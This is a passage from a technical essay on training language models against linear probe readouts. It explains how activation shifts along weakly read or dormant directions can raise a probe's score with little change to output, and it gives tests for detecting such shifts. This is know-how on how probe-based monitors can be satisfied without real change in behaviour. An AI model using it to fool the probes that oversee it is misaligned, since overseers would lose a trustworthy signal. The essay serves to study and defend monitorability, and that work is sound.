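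*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives some evidence from a real training run. In its harmfulness experiments, a high score meant harmful, so training pushed the score down. The loss also included a KL penalty on ordinary, harmless instructions, with a weight of 16 for Mistral 7B and 4 for Llama 3 8B. During training, the activations on harmful and harmless answers moved together along −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary. The two groups remained as easy to separate as before. Probes refitted after training reached an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before.

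This is not a clean test of an output penalty, because the penalty did not cover answers to harmful prompts, so the output there was free to change. Activations also moved on harmless answers, which were much like the text the penalty covered, while scores on general benchmarks stayed roughly constant. This is stronger evidence, and it is what one would expect if the shift had little effect on the output. However, movement along w does not by itself show which directions the shift used. Finding out would require comparing the whole shift with G.

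### Unread on one input and unread on all inputs

So far G has been a single matrix, but the Jacobian depends on the activation, so each text has its own G(x). A shift in a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output for a biography may have a large effect for a piece of code.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe the case of a single input x. Adding any vector from the null space of J(x) to a steering vector leaves the linearised output on x unchanged, so the two steering vectors cannot be distinguished from that output. Their experiments tested this more loosely, by adding random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and having classifiers rate the generated text for five traits such as formality and politeness. The ratings differed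 on average by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This result is consistent with a residual stream in which many directions have little effect on the output. It does not establish that any direction has no effect, because random vectors are not measured null directions and a trait classifier can miss other changes in the text.

A direction v is unread on every input only if G(x)v is zero for every x. We can check this with Ḡ, the average of G(x) over all inputs. Since vᵀG(x)v is never negative, its average, vᵀḠv, can be zero only if vᵀG(x)v is zero on essentially every input. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) proves that if a function has a single output and an eigenvalue of its averaged gradient matrix is zero, the function is constant along the corresponding eigenvector over its whole domain. The result therefore holds for large steps too.

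The later layers normally leave far fewer directions unread on every input than on any single input. If they read only 10 directions on each text, they leave 4,086 unread on that text in a stream of width 4,096. But across 410 texts they could read every direction in the stream, if they read a different ten on each.

Different weight changes can use the two kinds of direction. A bias adds the same shift δ on every text, so it changes the model's output by ½δᵀḠδ on average and needs directions that are unread or weakly read across all texts. A change ΔW to a layer's output matrix adds ΔW a, where a is the layer's internal activation, so the shift varies with the text. If ΔW = v uᵀ, the layer adds v in proportion to u·a. This change can use a direction v that is unread only on biographies if u·a is large on biographies and close to zero wherever the later layers read v.

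For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, with w = (0.5, 0.5), and there are two texts. The later layers depend only on the second dimension on text A, where G = diag(0, 1), and only on the first on text B, where G = diag(1, 0). The best bias for raising the score by 2 on both texts is δ = (2, 2), which changes the output by 2 nats on each. A matrix change can instead add (4, 0) on A and (0, 4) on B, which raises the score by the same amount without changing either output, provided that the layer's internal activations on the two texts are linearly independent. An analysis of Ḡ alone would miss this shift because every direction affects the output on at least one of the texts.

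With more groups of texts, the matrix needs a higher rank (more independent columns or rows) to give each group its own direction. The harmfulness experiments trained LoRA adapters, which are weight changes of limited rank, in this case 64. Each adapted matrix that writes to the stream could therefore give up to 64 groups their own directions. Weight changes in earlier layers can vary the shift further, because the nonlinear steps in between can switch it on for some texts and off for others.

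Input-dependent shifts matter most when training compares answers, because a uniform shift raises every answer's score equally and leaves the comparison unchanged. A shift that already varies between texts can also move along a direction only on the texts where that direction doesn't affect the model's output.

Similar distinctions exist for weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) distinguishes weight directions that can be changed freely over the whole data distribution from those that are free only on a subset of inputs, and its method looks for the second kind. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes broad regions of weight space where many settings implement a similar function. Settings that produce the same output can still give different readout scores, because the readout is not part of that function.

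### Using the formula on a real model

At a width of 4,096, G has nearly 17 million entries, and writing it out would take thousands of passes through the later layers. A standard iterative solver such as conjugate gradients can instead find the formula's (G + λI)⁻¹w using only products of G with a vector v. To compute Gv, you can add a small multiple of v to h and rerun the later layers to estimate Jv, then multiply by F and backpropagate the result to multiply by Jᵀ.

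Wang and colleagues use similar products on models with 8 billion parameters, but they keep only the 50 strongest directions of G and solve the problem within them. For a reward, this would leave out the weakly read directions, which allow a shift to raise the score with little change to what the model does.

The right λ is seldom known in advance, so it is best to report a curve over λ, as in the second table above, and compare the length of δ* with the typical size of the activations. The right λ also depends on the activations' units. Multiplying all activations by 10 divides G by 100, so the same λ would give a different answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this by tying their regularisation to a typical eigenvalue of G.

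Their steering results also give a rough idea of how much a better direction reduces side effects in practice. They changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and compared their method with steps along the raw concept direction that produced the same change. The raw direction disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B. These factors are far smaller than the 64 in the four-dimensional example. But their concept directions had no unread part, and their procedure required a fixed amount of movement along the raw direction at each step, which limits how far it can turn towards directions that disturb predictions less. The reduction could be larger for an ordinary probe and has to be calculated for that probe.

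### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses the Jacobian at the current activation, so it may be inaccurate for a longer shift, which can reach activations where the later layers behave differently. Wang and colleagues derive a length within which the error in the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence stays below a chosen fraction. That length is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions used. In the example, all else being equal, the guaranteed length is 400 times shorter for the third direction than for the first, although the third direction needs a longer shift. There is no guarantee for an unread direction. The output probabilities can still change in proportion to ‖δ‖², and the KL divergence in proportion to ‖δ‖⁴, so the shift of length 20 may produce a large KL divergence even though the predicted value is zero. One should add δ* to the activations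 and measure the actual KL divergence before relying on the predicted one.

For large shifts, the formula's direction may stay more accurate than its predicted KL divergence. On small synthetic models, Wang and colleagues took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the guaranteed length, and the formula's direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the direction that minimised the KL divergence. Those models were simple enough to solve exactly, so the direction may be less accurate in a trained transformer.

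Gradient descent generally will not find δ* either. It changes weights, which can produce only some shifts, and it starts in the direction that raises the score fastest, rather than the one that changes the output least for the same increase in score. In the four-dimensional example, gradient ascent on a bias with steps of 0.1 and no KL penalty moves straight along w. It raises the score by 2 in 20 steps and changes the output by 4.43 nats.

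With the output penalty at β = 1, each step adds 0.1(w − Gδ) to the bias. The shift stops growing at 0.7/4 ≈ 0.18 along the first direction and at 0.5 along the second, because there the penalty balances the reward. The penalty barely slows growth along the third. After 65 steps the score has risen by 2, the shift is about (0.18, 0.50, 3.15, 0.65), and the output has changed by 0.24 nats. That is more than three times the change at the optimum for λ = 0.01, but about 1/19 of the change without the penalty.

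## Test what a large shift does

The penalty formula holds only for small shifts, but training on a readout can produce much larger ones. In the four-dimensional example, the shift with the lowest penalty at λ = 0.01 was 3.9 units long, and a shift along the unread direction alone had to be 20 units long. Shifts this large can weaken the other signals in the stream or trigger computations that ordinary text never does. Later layers may also undo part of the shift.

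### Normalisation

Every attention module and MLP reads a rescaled copy of the stream. The usual rescaling, RMS normalisation, divides h by its root-mean-square size, ‖h‖/√d, and then multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. Doubling h therefore doesn't change what the next module reads.

Suppose h has length R, and training adds a component of length α at a right angle to h, in a direction that no later weight matrix reads. The activation's length grows to √(R² + α²), so the normalisation multiplies everything else the next module reads by

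R / √(R² + α²)

With R = 10, a component of length 3.9 leaves 93% of the original signal, and one of length 20 leaves 45%.

At the last layer, the final matrix is applied directly to the normalised stream, so all logits shrink by this factor, which has much the same effect as raising the sampling temperature. A model that gave one token 90% and another 10% would give the first 88.6% after the shorter shift and 73% after the longer one, with KL divergences of 0.001 and 0.09 nats.

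For small α the factor is about 1 − α²/(2R²). It has no term proportional to α, so the Jacobian does not contain the effect and G gives the shift a value of zero. A component that overlaps with h changes the activation's length in proportion to α, and that change appears in G. In GPT-2, a shift of the mean never weakens the other signals, because the model subtracts the mean before rescaling.

Adding a component at a right angle to the activation and then rescaling turns the activation by arctan(α/R). The two shifts above turn it by 21° and 63°. The plateau experiments described below use such angles.

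Later layers usually make the stream longer, which reduces the relative weight of an unread component. If the rest of the stream grows from 10 to 30 while the component stays at 20, the factor rises from 45% to 83%. But the layers in between have read a weakened signal, so they may have written something different. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case. For very long activations, in models that normalise the update, a block of layers returned roughly its input plus a fixed vector. There, the shift makes up nearly all of what the layers read, and the text has little influence on what they add.

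### Dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues call a subspace causally disconnected if changing the activation's component in it never changes the output. They call a subspace dormant if giving that component the values it takes on other ordinary inputs barely changes the output, but some other value changes it substantially. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small for a subspace that all later weight matrices map to zero, and found none.

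Their minimal example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but any other value would change the output. The third carries the signal. If the input is x = 1 and we patch in the value from x′ = 5 only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as changing the input to 5 would give, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The first unit's difference between the two inputs determines the size of the patch, and the resulting change in the second unit changes the output.

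A shift can also involve the dormant unit, h₂, when the readout puts no weight on it. A regularised probe for x would split its weight equally between the two units that vary, giving w = (½, 0, ½). The shortest shift that raises this probe's score by 1 without changing the output is (1.11, −0.44, 0.89). Raising h₃ adds 0.89 to the output, and lowering h₂ subtracts 0.89. These changes cancel exactly because the network is linear. In a transformer, the shift would give h₂ a value that it never had on ordinary text, and a Jacobian measured at h₂ = 0 may be wrong there.

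In this example G reflects the dormant unit, since any movement of h₂ changes the output immediately. A threshold is harder to detect. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, u·h − 5), where u is a unit vector, and u·h lies between −2 and 2 on ordinary text. The neuron is always off on such text, so it contributes nothing to G. A shift of length 3.9 that has a cosine of 0.3 with u adds about 1.2 to u·h, and the neuron stays off. A shift of length 20 in the same direction adds 6, which switches the neuron on for every text where u·h was above −1.

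Makelov and colleagues found a dormant pathway in GPT-2 Small using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, John hands something over, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. They still trained a direction in that MLP's hidden activations so that patching along it would make the model name John. The MLP has 3,072 hidden dimensions and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on what it writes. The researchers measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell, where 100% means that the preference disappeared on average.

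| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% |
| Only the remaining part | 13.5% |
| The MLP's whole hidden activation | −8% |

The disconnected part cannot affect the output by itself, but the patch loses most of its effect when that part is removed. In the residual stream, by contrast, a direction trained after layer 8 had an effect of 140.7%, and 127.5% remained after removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads. Makelov and colleagues argue that the stream is less prone to the problem because every update at a token has to pass through it. The evidence for dormant pathways is therefore stronger inside an MLP than in the residual stream, where most readouts take their activations.

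Researchers also dispute whether the pathway in the MLP was dormant at all. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the table, the rest of the MLP's activation would have to account for about −55 percentage points. Makelov and colleagues themselves mention this reading, in which two parts carry the same information and normally cancel. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces instead of always rewarding a larger one, most of the excess disappeared.

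Both explanations suggest that training on a readout reward can change the output in a way that ordinary inputs don't, if it shifts one part of an activation without the part that usually moves with it. A reward that grows with w·h also has no set upper limit, although it rewards the score and not the change in output.

### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) divide off-distribution activations into harmless and pernicious ones. A harmless change lies in what they call the behavioural null space, the set of vectors that leave the output the same when added to any activation in a set X. A pernicious change activates pathways that ordinary inputs do not use, or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. If X contains only activations from the training prompts,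 a shift that is harmless by this definition may still change the output on other prompts.

An activation can be off-distribution even if each of its parts is ordinary. Grant and colleagues give the example of a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41r from the centre. Similarly, when training gives the activation of a false claim the score of a true one, the score and the rest of the activation are each within their normal range, but the model may never have produced them together.

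The reward does not measure what later layers do with the shifted activations. If the shift changes the text of a training answer, the reward and the KL penalty at least apply to the new text. But if it switches on a neuron only on prompts that training never included, nothing in the run discourages the result, and the weight change is still there when someone uses the model on those prompts.

Injecting a vector into a model's activations can have effects unrelated to the concept the vector represents. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as dust or betrayal to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The strongest injections at layer 0 raised the log-odds of "yes" over "no" by 3.19. The increase was 3.22 on questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can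 breathe underwater without equipment, which multiplies the odds of a wrong "yes" by about 25. Finlayson and colleagues moved Llama 3 8B's activation at a single token along a refusal direction, and the model refused a harmless request. Researchers added these shifts by hand, so the experiments do not show that training on a readout would produce the same shifts.

No accepted method distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones in advance. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to check a method against. Measuring the output directly, at several sizes of shift and on varied text, avoids the need for such a method.

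### Correction by later layers

A large shift in a model's activations sometimes has little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moves the activation after the first layer gradually from one prompt's value to another's. The output hardly changes while the activation stays within a stable region, then changes sharply at the region's boundary. A path between two prompts typically crosses one boundary, though hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off along it. Randomly initialised models have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with more training and larger models.

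A flat region of this kind, or plateau, makes it easier to raise a readout with little change to the output. The readout scores the activation before the later layers act on it, so the score includes the whole shift, while the output depends only on the part of the shift that remains after those layers.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far plateaus extend in different directions. They turned the activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could produce, using the median over 30 short prompts.

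Their question was whether the later layers treat directions that represent features differently from others. Theory predicts that they should, because a network that stores features in overlapping directions has to suppress small overlaps while it keeps real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the components of the mixture at the point where the plateau breaks, each divided by the component that breaks it along that direction alone. (They measure components by the sine of the angle.) The boundary then fits

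|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, the shape that a quadratic function such as ½δᵀGδ would give. If p is greater than 2, a shift in a mixture of the directions has to go further than the ellipse predicts to reach the boundary, so the individual directions are special.

The mean of p was 2.42 for 318 pairs of concept directions, such as gender, past tense or French. It was 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, and 2.21 for directions optimised to disturb later layers. Random directions, principal components and averaged differences between unrelated prompts had means of 2.03 to 2.05. For concept directions, p stayed above 2 in six models and when the response was measured as the KL divergence of the output.

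To leave the plateau, a shift along an even mixture of two features must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as p = 2 predicts, which is only about 5% longer at p = 2.3. In a toy network with known features, the difference between features and random directions was larger. A shift left the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3 along a single feature, 4.70 along an even mixture of two, and 5.93 along a random direction. In Gemma, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by KL divergence. The choice of direction therefore matters much more than the exact shape of the boundary. The exponent also gives little evidence about whether G, measured at zero, predicts how large a shift can be before it leaves the plateau.

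Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may reflect learned robustness in general, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface near ordinary ones. Either way, a shift along a probe direction that matches a feature the model uses should leave the plateau sooner than a shift in a random direction. The shift that raises the readout with the least effect on the model's output avoids the directions that later layers respond to, so it will probably stay on the plateau longer.

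Finlayson and colleagues followed circular paths through pairs of natural activations and measured how strongly the later layers spread neighbouring points apart. Each activation in a pair lay in its own basin, a region where the layers draw points together, and a barrier of strong spreading separated the two basins. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance shared a basin. The height of the barrier alone distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. The later layers make a shift that stays inside a basin smaller relative to its surroundings, but if the shift crosses the barrier, their correction keeps the activation in the new basin.

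### What survives of a shift

Hahami and colleagues tracked an injected vector through the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The component along the injected direction decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the residual streams with and without the injection returned towards 1. These results suggest that the model recovers, but they do not show that the injection has no further effect. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the sentence that contained it, so information about the injection reached other tokens before the injection faded. With early injections, the model could identify which of ten sentences was affected with up to 88% accuracy.

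The cosine can also return towards 1 because the stream grows. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) separates this growth from changes in the displacement itself. By the output, displacements were 1.1 to 3.1 times their original size, but the stream had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7 over the same layers, so much of the apparent recovery was dilution. Relative to the stream, 26 to 53% of a displacement added at depth 8 remained, compared with 51 to 71% at depth 14 and 79 to 102% at depth 20. Random displacements faded about twice as strongly as structured ones, so a test with random directions alone would overestimate the recovery from a shift that training has shaped.

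In other experiments, later layers actively reversed the shift. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) rotates a narrow subspace close to the model's prediction almost completely away from its original orientation, about an eighth of the way through the model. In seven dense models, later layers brought the subspace back to within 0.19 to 1.72 degrees of that orientation. Recovery was weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights on each token. In one of these models, up to about 30 degrees of the rotation remained on a more diverse set of prompts.

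How fully later layers correct a shift also depends on its size. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by removing noise over many steps, and changes their internal estimate of how far that process has gone. After a change at layer 6, probes in the final layers gave nearly the same values as without it. But when the target value was extreme, a difference remained even in deep layers, which a test using only small shifts would have missed.

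A shift can also change direction and keep its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains steering vectors with reinforcement learning at different layers, and they improve reasoning about equally. But the change an early vector causes in later layers soon becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. A projection onto a fixed direction would miss most of this change, so measuring the output is safer.

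### Running the perturbation test

The test adds the candidate shift at several lengths and compares its effect on the output with that of other shifts of the same length.

1. Choose the candidates. Before training, use w itself and the cheapest shift for several values of λ. After training, use the measured difference between the trained model's activations and the frozen copy's on the same text.
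2. Add each candidate at the readout layer, on the tokens that the readout scores. Use lengths from a small fraction of the one that gives the desired rise in score to about twice that length.
3. Rerun the later layers and sum the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions over all later tokens. Do this on the training prompts and on unrelated text, such as code or other languages.
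4. Repeat the measurement with the baselines below.
5. Plot KL divergence against length, together with the prediction ½δᵀGδ.

| Baseline | How to make it | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Draw all directions with equal probability | The length of the shift |
| Covariance-matched random direction | Draw two vectors from a Gaussian with the activations' mean and covariance, and subtract one from the other | Also how much activations normally vary in each direction |
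| Difference of real activations | Subtract the activations on two unrelated texts | Also the combinations of features that occur in real text |
| Averaged real differences | Average about 30 such differences | Also the averaging behind a readout made from mean activations |

The baseline direction should be the difference between two real activations, neither of which is the one under test. Earlier work moved each activation x towards another activation y, along y − x, which contains −x and so weakens everything x represents. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions containing −x changed GPT-2 Small's output more than differences between two other activations did. Once Lee and Heimersheim removed −x, the gap between real and covariance-matched directions was minimal. Most shifts from a readout reward add something without removing x,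 so a baseline containing −x would make them look more harmless than they are.

Isotropic directions have the opposite fault, because they mostly point where activations seldom vary. Lee and Heimersheim found that isotropic directions changed the output less than covariance-matched ones. A candidate direction can therefore have more effect than isotropic noise and still have less than an ordinary change in the text. Even covariance matching does not make an activation natural. Finlayson and colleagues could separate natural activations from covariance-matched ones by how much their length changed over a block of layers, and the highest AUC for each model ranged from 0.965 to 0.997.

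On logarithmic axes, a curve with slope 2 agrees with the quadratic formula. A slope of 4 suggests an unread direction whose effect comes from normalisation or another second-order term. Rerunning the later layers with the scaling factors held at their original values isolates the effect of normalisation. A sudden rise suggests the end of a plateau or a dormant direction, in which case text generated on both sides of the rise is worth reading.

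Lee and Heimersheim tested a case close to a readout reward. They used sparse autoencoders trained to minimise the change in GPT-2's output, so the error in rebuilding an activation was a shift selected for having little effect. When they extended these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer were 82 apart on average. The training had found directions that had little effect only up to a certain length.

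The quadratic formula is still useful for finding candidates. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of a shift on GPT-2's loss could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with the shift's direction, and depended only weakly on its length. A first-order estimate from the gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small shifts and at later layers. For a long shift at an early layer, the measured curve should take precedence over the estimate.

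The plot should show high percentiles as well as the mean, because an average can hide rare effects. If a shift causes a divergence of 5 nats on 1% of prompts and 0.001 on the rest, the mean is only about 0.05. A second plot, of KL divergence against the rise in score, is also useful because a random direction in a stream of width 4,096 typically raises the score only about 1/64 as much as a shift of the same length along w. The first plot shows whether the later layers respond unusually little to the candidate, and the second shows how much the output changes for a given gain in reward.

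Training can also change the later layers. The readout's gradient does not reach them, but the gradient of a KL penalty does, and it can train them to produce the old output from a shifted activation. A shift that changed the output before training may then no longer change it. Repeating the test on saved checkpoints, using each checkpoint's own later layers, can show whether this has happened.

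## Choose the readout layer

The sensitivity matrix G depends on every layer after the readout, so equally accurate probes at different depths can differ greatly in how much the output must change to raise their scores. An early readout is followed by more layers that could respond to a shift in the activations. But the combined effect of many layers tends to depend on fewer directions, so these layers may respond only weakly to much of the stream. A late readout has few layers after it, and its activations pass almost directly to the final matrix. Published estimates of how many directions matter range from about 3 to about 1,990, largely because researchers measured different things.

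### From the readout layer to the output

Each layer adds something to the stream. The Jacobian of layer k, which turns a small change before the layer into the change after it, therefore has the form

A_k = I + B_k

where B_k is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. In a model with L layers, a shift δ after layer ℓ becomes A_L ⋯ A_{ℓ+1} δ at the end. The final normalisation and the final matrix then turn it into a change in the logits.

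If no later layer reads a direction v, then B_k v = 0 for every later layer k, and v reaches the final matrix unchanged. A shift along v then leaves the output unchanged only if the final matrix does not read v either. A later layer can also remove the shift by adding −v whenever it receives v. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes nearly this in layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, which shrinks the extremely long activations of some tokens. A linear approximation of what that layer adds has an eigenvector close to the direction of the long activations, with a large negative eigenvalue. A readout before the layer could therefore score a component that the layer mostly removes.

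*Stories in Space* (2026) tests something close to a readout reward by adding the weights of linear probes to the stream. Adding them at a single layer caused a change that probes detected there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Probes at later layers could miss a change that had only rotated, but the unchanged behaviour suggests that little of the effect remained. Adding the weights across a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

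The layer's depth also determines which predictions a shift can affect. A shift at an early layer can affect every later prediction through attention, but a shift after the last attention module affects only the prediction of the next token. To include the later predictions, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* computes a separate G for each output position, keeping the tokens in between fixed to the observed text.

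At the last layer, only the G for the next token remains, and it is close to zero wherever that token is nearly certain. Raising a token's logit by a small amount t changes the output by about 0.125t² nats if the token's probability is 50%, and by about 0.0005t² nats if it is 99.9%. A late readout that averages over all the tokens of a claim therefore includes many positions where a small shift has almost no effect on the output, such as the middle of a long name.

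### Small singular values in the final matrix

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. The final matrix can usually read every direction, but it may read some very weakly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines GPT-2's final matrix, which maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens. At about the 755th singular value, the values drop sharply to nearly zero, so roughly 13 directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. They make the residual stream vector longer, which lowers the model's confidence through the final normalisation.

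According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), directions like these account for a substantial part of the stream's length. Removing the information along some of them hardly changed the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, but removing it along others changed the entropy much more than removing random directions did. A further test suggested that this larger effect passes through the normalisation.

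A truth probe near the last layer could put weight on such directions, because uncertainty partly predicts whether a claim is true, as Obeso and colleagues found. Training could then raise the probe's score by changing the norm of the residual stream, which would change the model's confidence but not its most likely answer.

A direction with a small singular value can still be strongly read, because singular values weight all tokens equally, while G weights them by their probability. Suppose a unit step in one direction changes the logits of 50,000 tokens by +0.1 or −0.1, which gives a singular value of about 22. A unit step in a second direction changes only two logits, one by +1 and the other by −1, which gives a singular value of 1.4. If the model is choosing between those two tokens with equal probability, the second step changes the output by about 0.5 nats, and the first changes it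 by at most 0.005.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) sorts the directions of the final state into twenty equal bands by singular value and reports that the smallest directions matter more than their singular values suggest. For a late readout, it is therefore better to calculate G on real text than to assume that changes along any direction with a small singular value leave the model's predictions unchanged.

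### How depth concentrates the map

Small differences between directions can multiply over many layers. If each of 30 layers multiplies the length of one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.95, the first ends up 17 times its original length and the second 0.21 times, a ratio of 81. Since G depends on squared lengths, its eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 6,600.

This example assumes that all layers stretch the same direction. Real layers mostly don't, so their combined effect has to be measured. Wang and colleagues show that directions that no module reads at all need not accumulate over many layers, even though normalisation removes some directions from what each module reads.

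An earlier readout point can have more weakly read directions than a later one. If the layer between the two points shrinks every direction, at least as many eigenvalues of G fall below any fixed threshold at the earlier point as at the later one. But trained layers also stretch some directions, so the earlier point can have either more or fewer eigenvalues below the threshold.

Most studies report the effective rank instead of counting eigenvalues below a threshold. For G it is

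effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = gᵢ / Σ gⱼ

The effective number of directions equals d if all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if a single direction carries the whole effect. Wang and colleagues calculated it exactly for GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, on 100 texts per layer. The median was 131 at layer 11, 117 at layer 9, 29 at layer 6 and 18 at layer 3.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied larger models. They computed the Jacobian of each layer on 1,000 text samples, multiplied together the Jacobians from a given layer through the last, and calculated the product's effective rank from its squared singular values. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for all 32 layers. It fell most steeply in the early layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, the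 effective rank for the whole model was 5.9.

Training produces much of this concentration. The effective rank for the whole of OLMo 3 7B fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it (55.5 in a separate calculation), a factor of six to eight. The paper describes the fall as two orders of magnitude, which fits only if the starting value is 4,006, the figure for the untrained model's last layer alone.

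Several details of the method limit what these numbers mean for a readout:

- Fernando and Guitchounts kept at most 512 singular values for Llama and for the products in OLMo, so those effective ranks could not exceed 512. The true values behind 436 and 326 may be much higher. The value of 4,006 came from a full decomposition, so it is not comparable with Llama's 436.
- They ran each layer on a single token in isolation, which leaves out everything that attention passes to other tokens.
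- Their map ends at the final residual state. A direction that the final matrix hardly reads counts as much as any other.

The concentration also depends on how the trained layers map input directions to output directions. Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's average Jacobian into a part that contains its eigenvalues and a remainder that makes its input and output directions differ. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and replacing it with a random matrix of the same overall size raised the rank to 216. Further training, including training on a readout reward, could therefore change the concentration.

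A map with a low effective rank can still respond strongly to directions outside the few that dominate it. Suppose a map has 4,096 singular values, all equal to 1. If seven of them rise to 100, the effective rank falls from 4,096 to about 12, but a shift along any of the other 4,089 directions changes the final state exactly as much as before.

The shift that raises the readout with the least effect on what the model does depends mainly on the small eigenvalues of G, which have little influence on the effective rank. In GPT-2 Small, the effective rank fell by a factor of seven from layer 11 to layer 3, while the reported ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue only about doubled.

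### Why the estimates disagree

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B affect the output. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) finds that a small number of directions at the same layer account for most of the effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of directions in two other models have no effect. The table compares their methods.

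| Source | Directions that matter | Effect measured on | Inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts, Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 6.7 of 4,096 | Final residual state | 1,000 samples | Effective rank of multiplied Jacobians |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 18 to 131 of 768 | Next-token probabilities | One text at a time | Effective rank of the full G |
| Wang and colleagues, two 8B models | 3 to 6 of 4,096 | Next-token probabilities | One text at a time | Effective rank within 50 directions |
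| *Shaped SAEs*, Gemma-2-2B | A small number | Final residual state | Averaged Jacobian | Singular values |
| Sarkar and Deka, Gemma-2-2B | About 1,990 of 2,304 | Output probabilities | Average over 200 prompts | Extrapolated count of features above a threshold |
| Venkatesh and Kurapath, Llama-3.1-8B | 57 to 63 of 4,096 | Nothing downstream | 200 prompts | Count of activation variances above a threshold |

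A single prediction often depends on very few directions. If the model splits its probability between two tokens, only the difference between their logits matters, so G has essentially one nonzero eigenvalue at any layer. Averaging G over many texts includes the directions that matter for each text. Wang and colleagues could therefore find few directions on single texts even if many more matter across all texts. Their figures for the 8B models also cannot exceed 50, because they kept only 50 directions. Llama-3-8B showed no steady trend with depth (4.3, 5.6 and 4.5 at layers 8, 16 and 24).

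Averaging the Jacobians themselves has the opposite effect. If a direction raises a logit on half the texts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the two effects cancel in the average Jacobian, even though the direction affects every text. *Shaped SAEs* averages Jacobians this way, so its results may understate how many directions matter. Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied averaged Jacobians in the calculation that gave 7.1 for Llama.

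#### The estimate of 1,990

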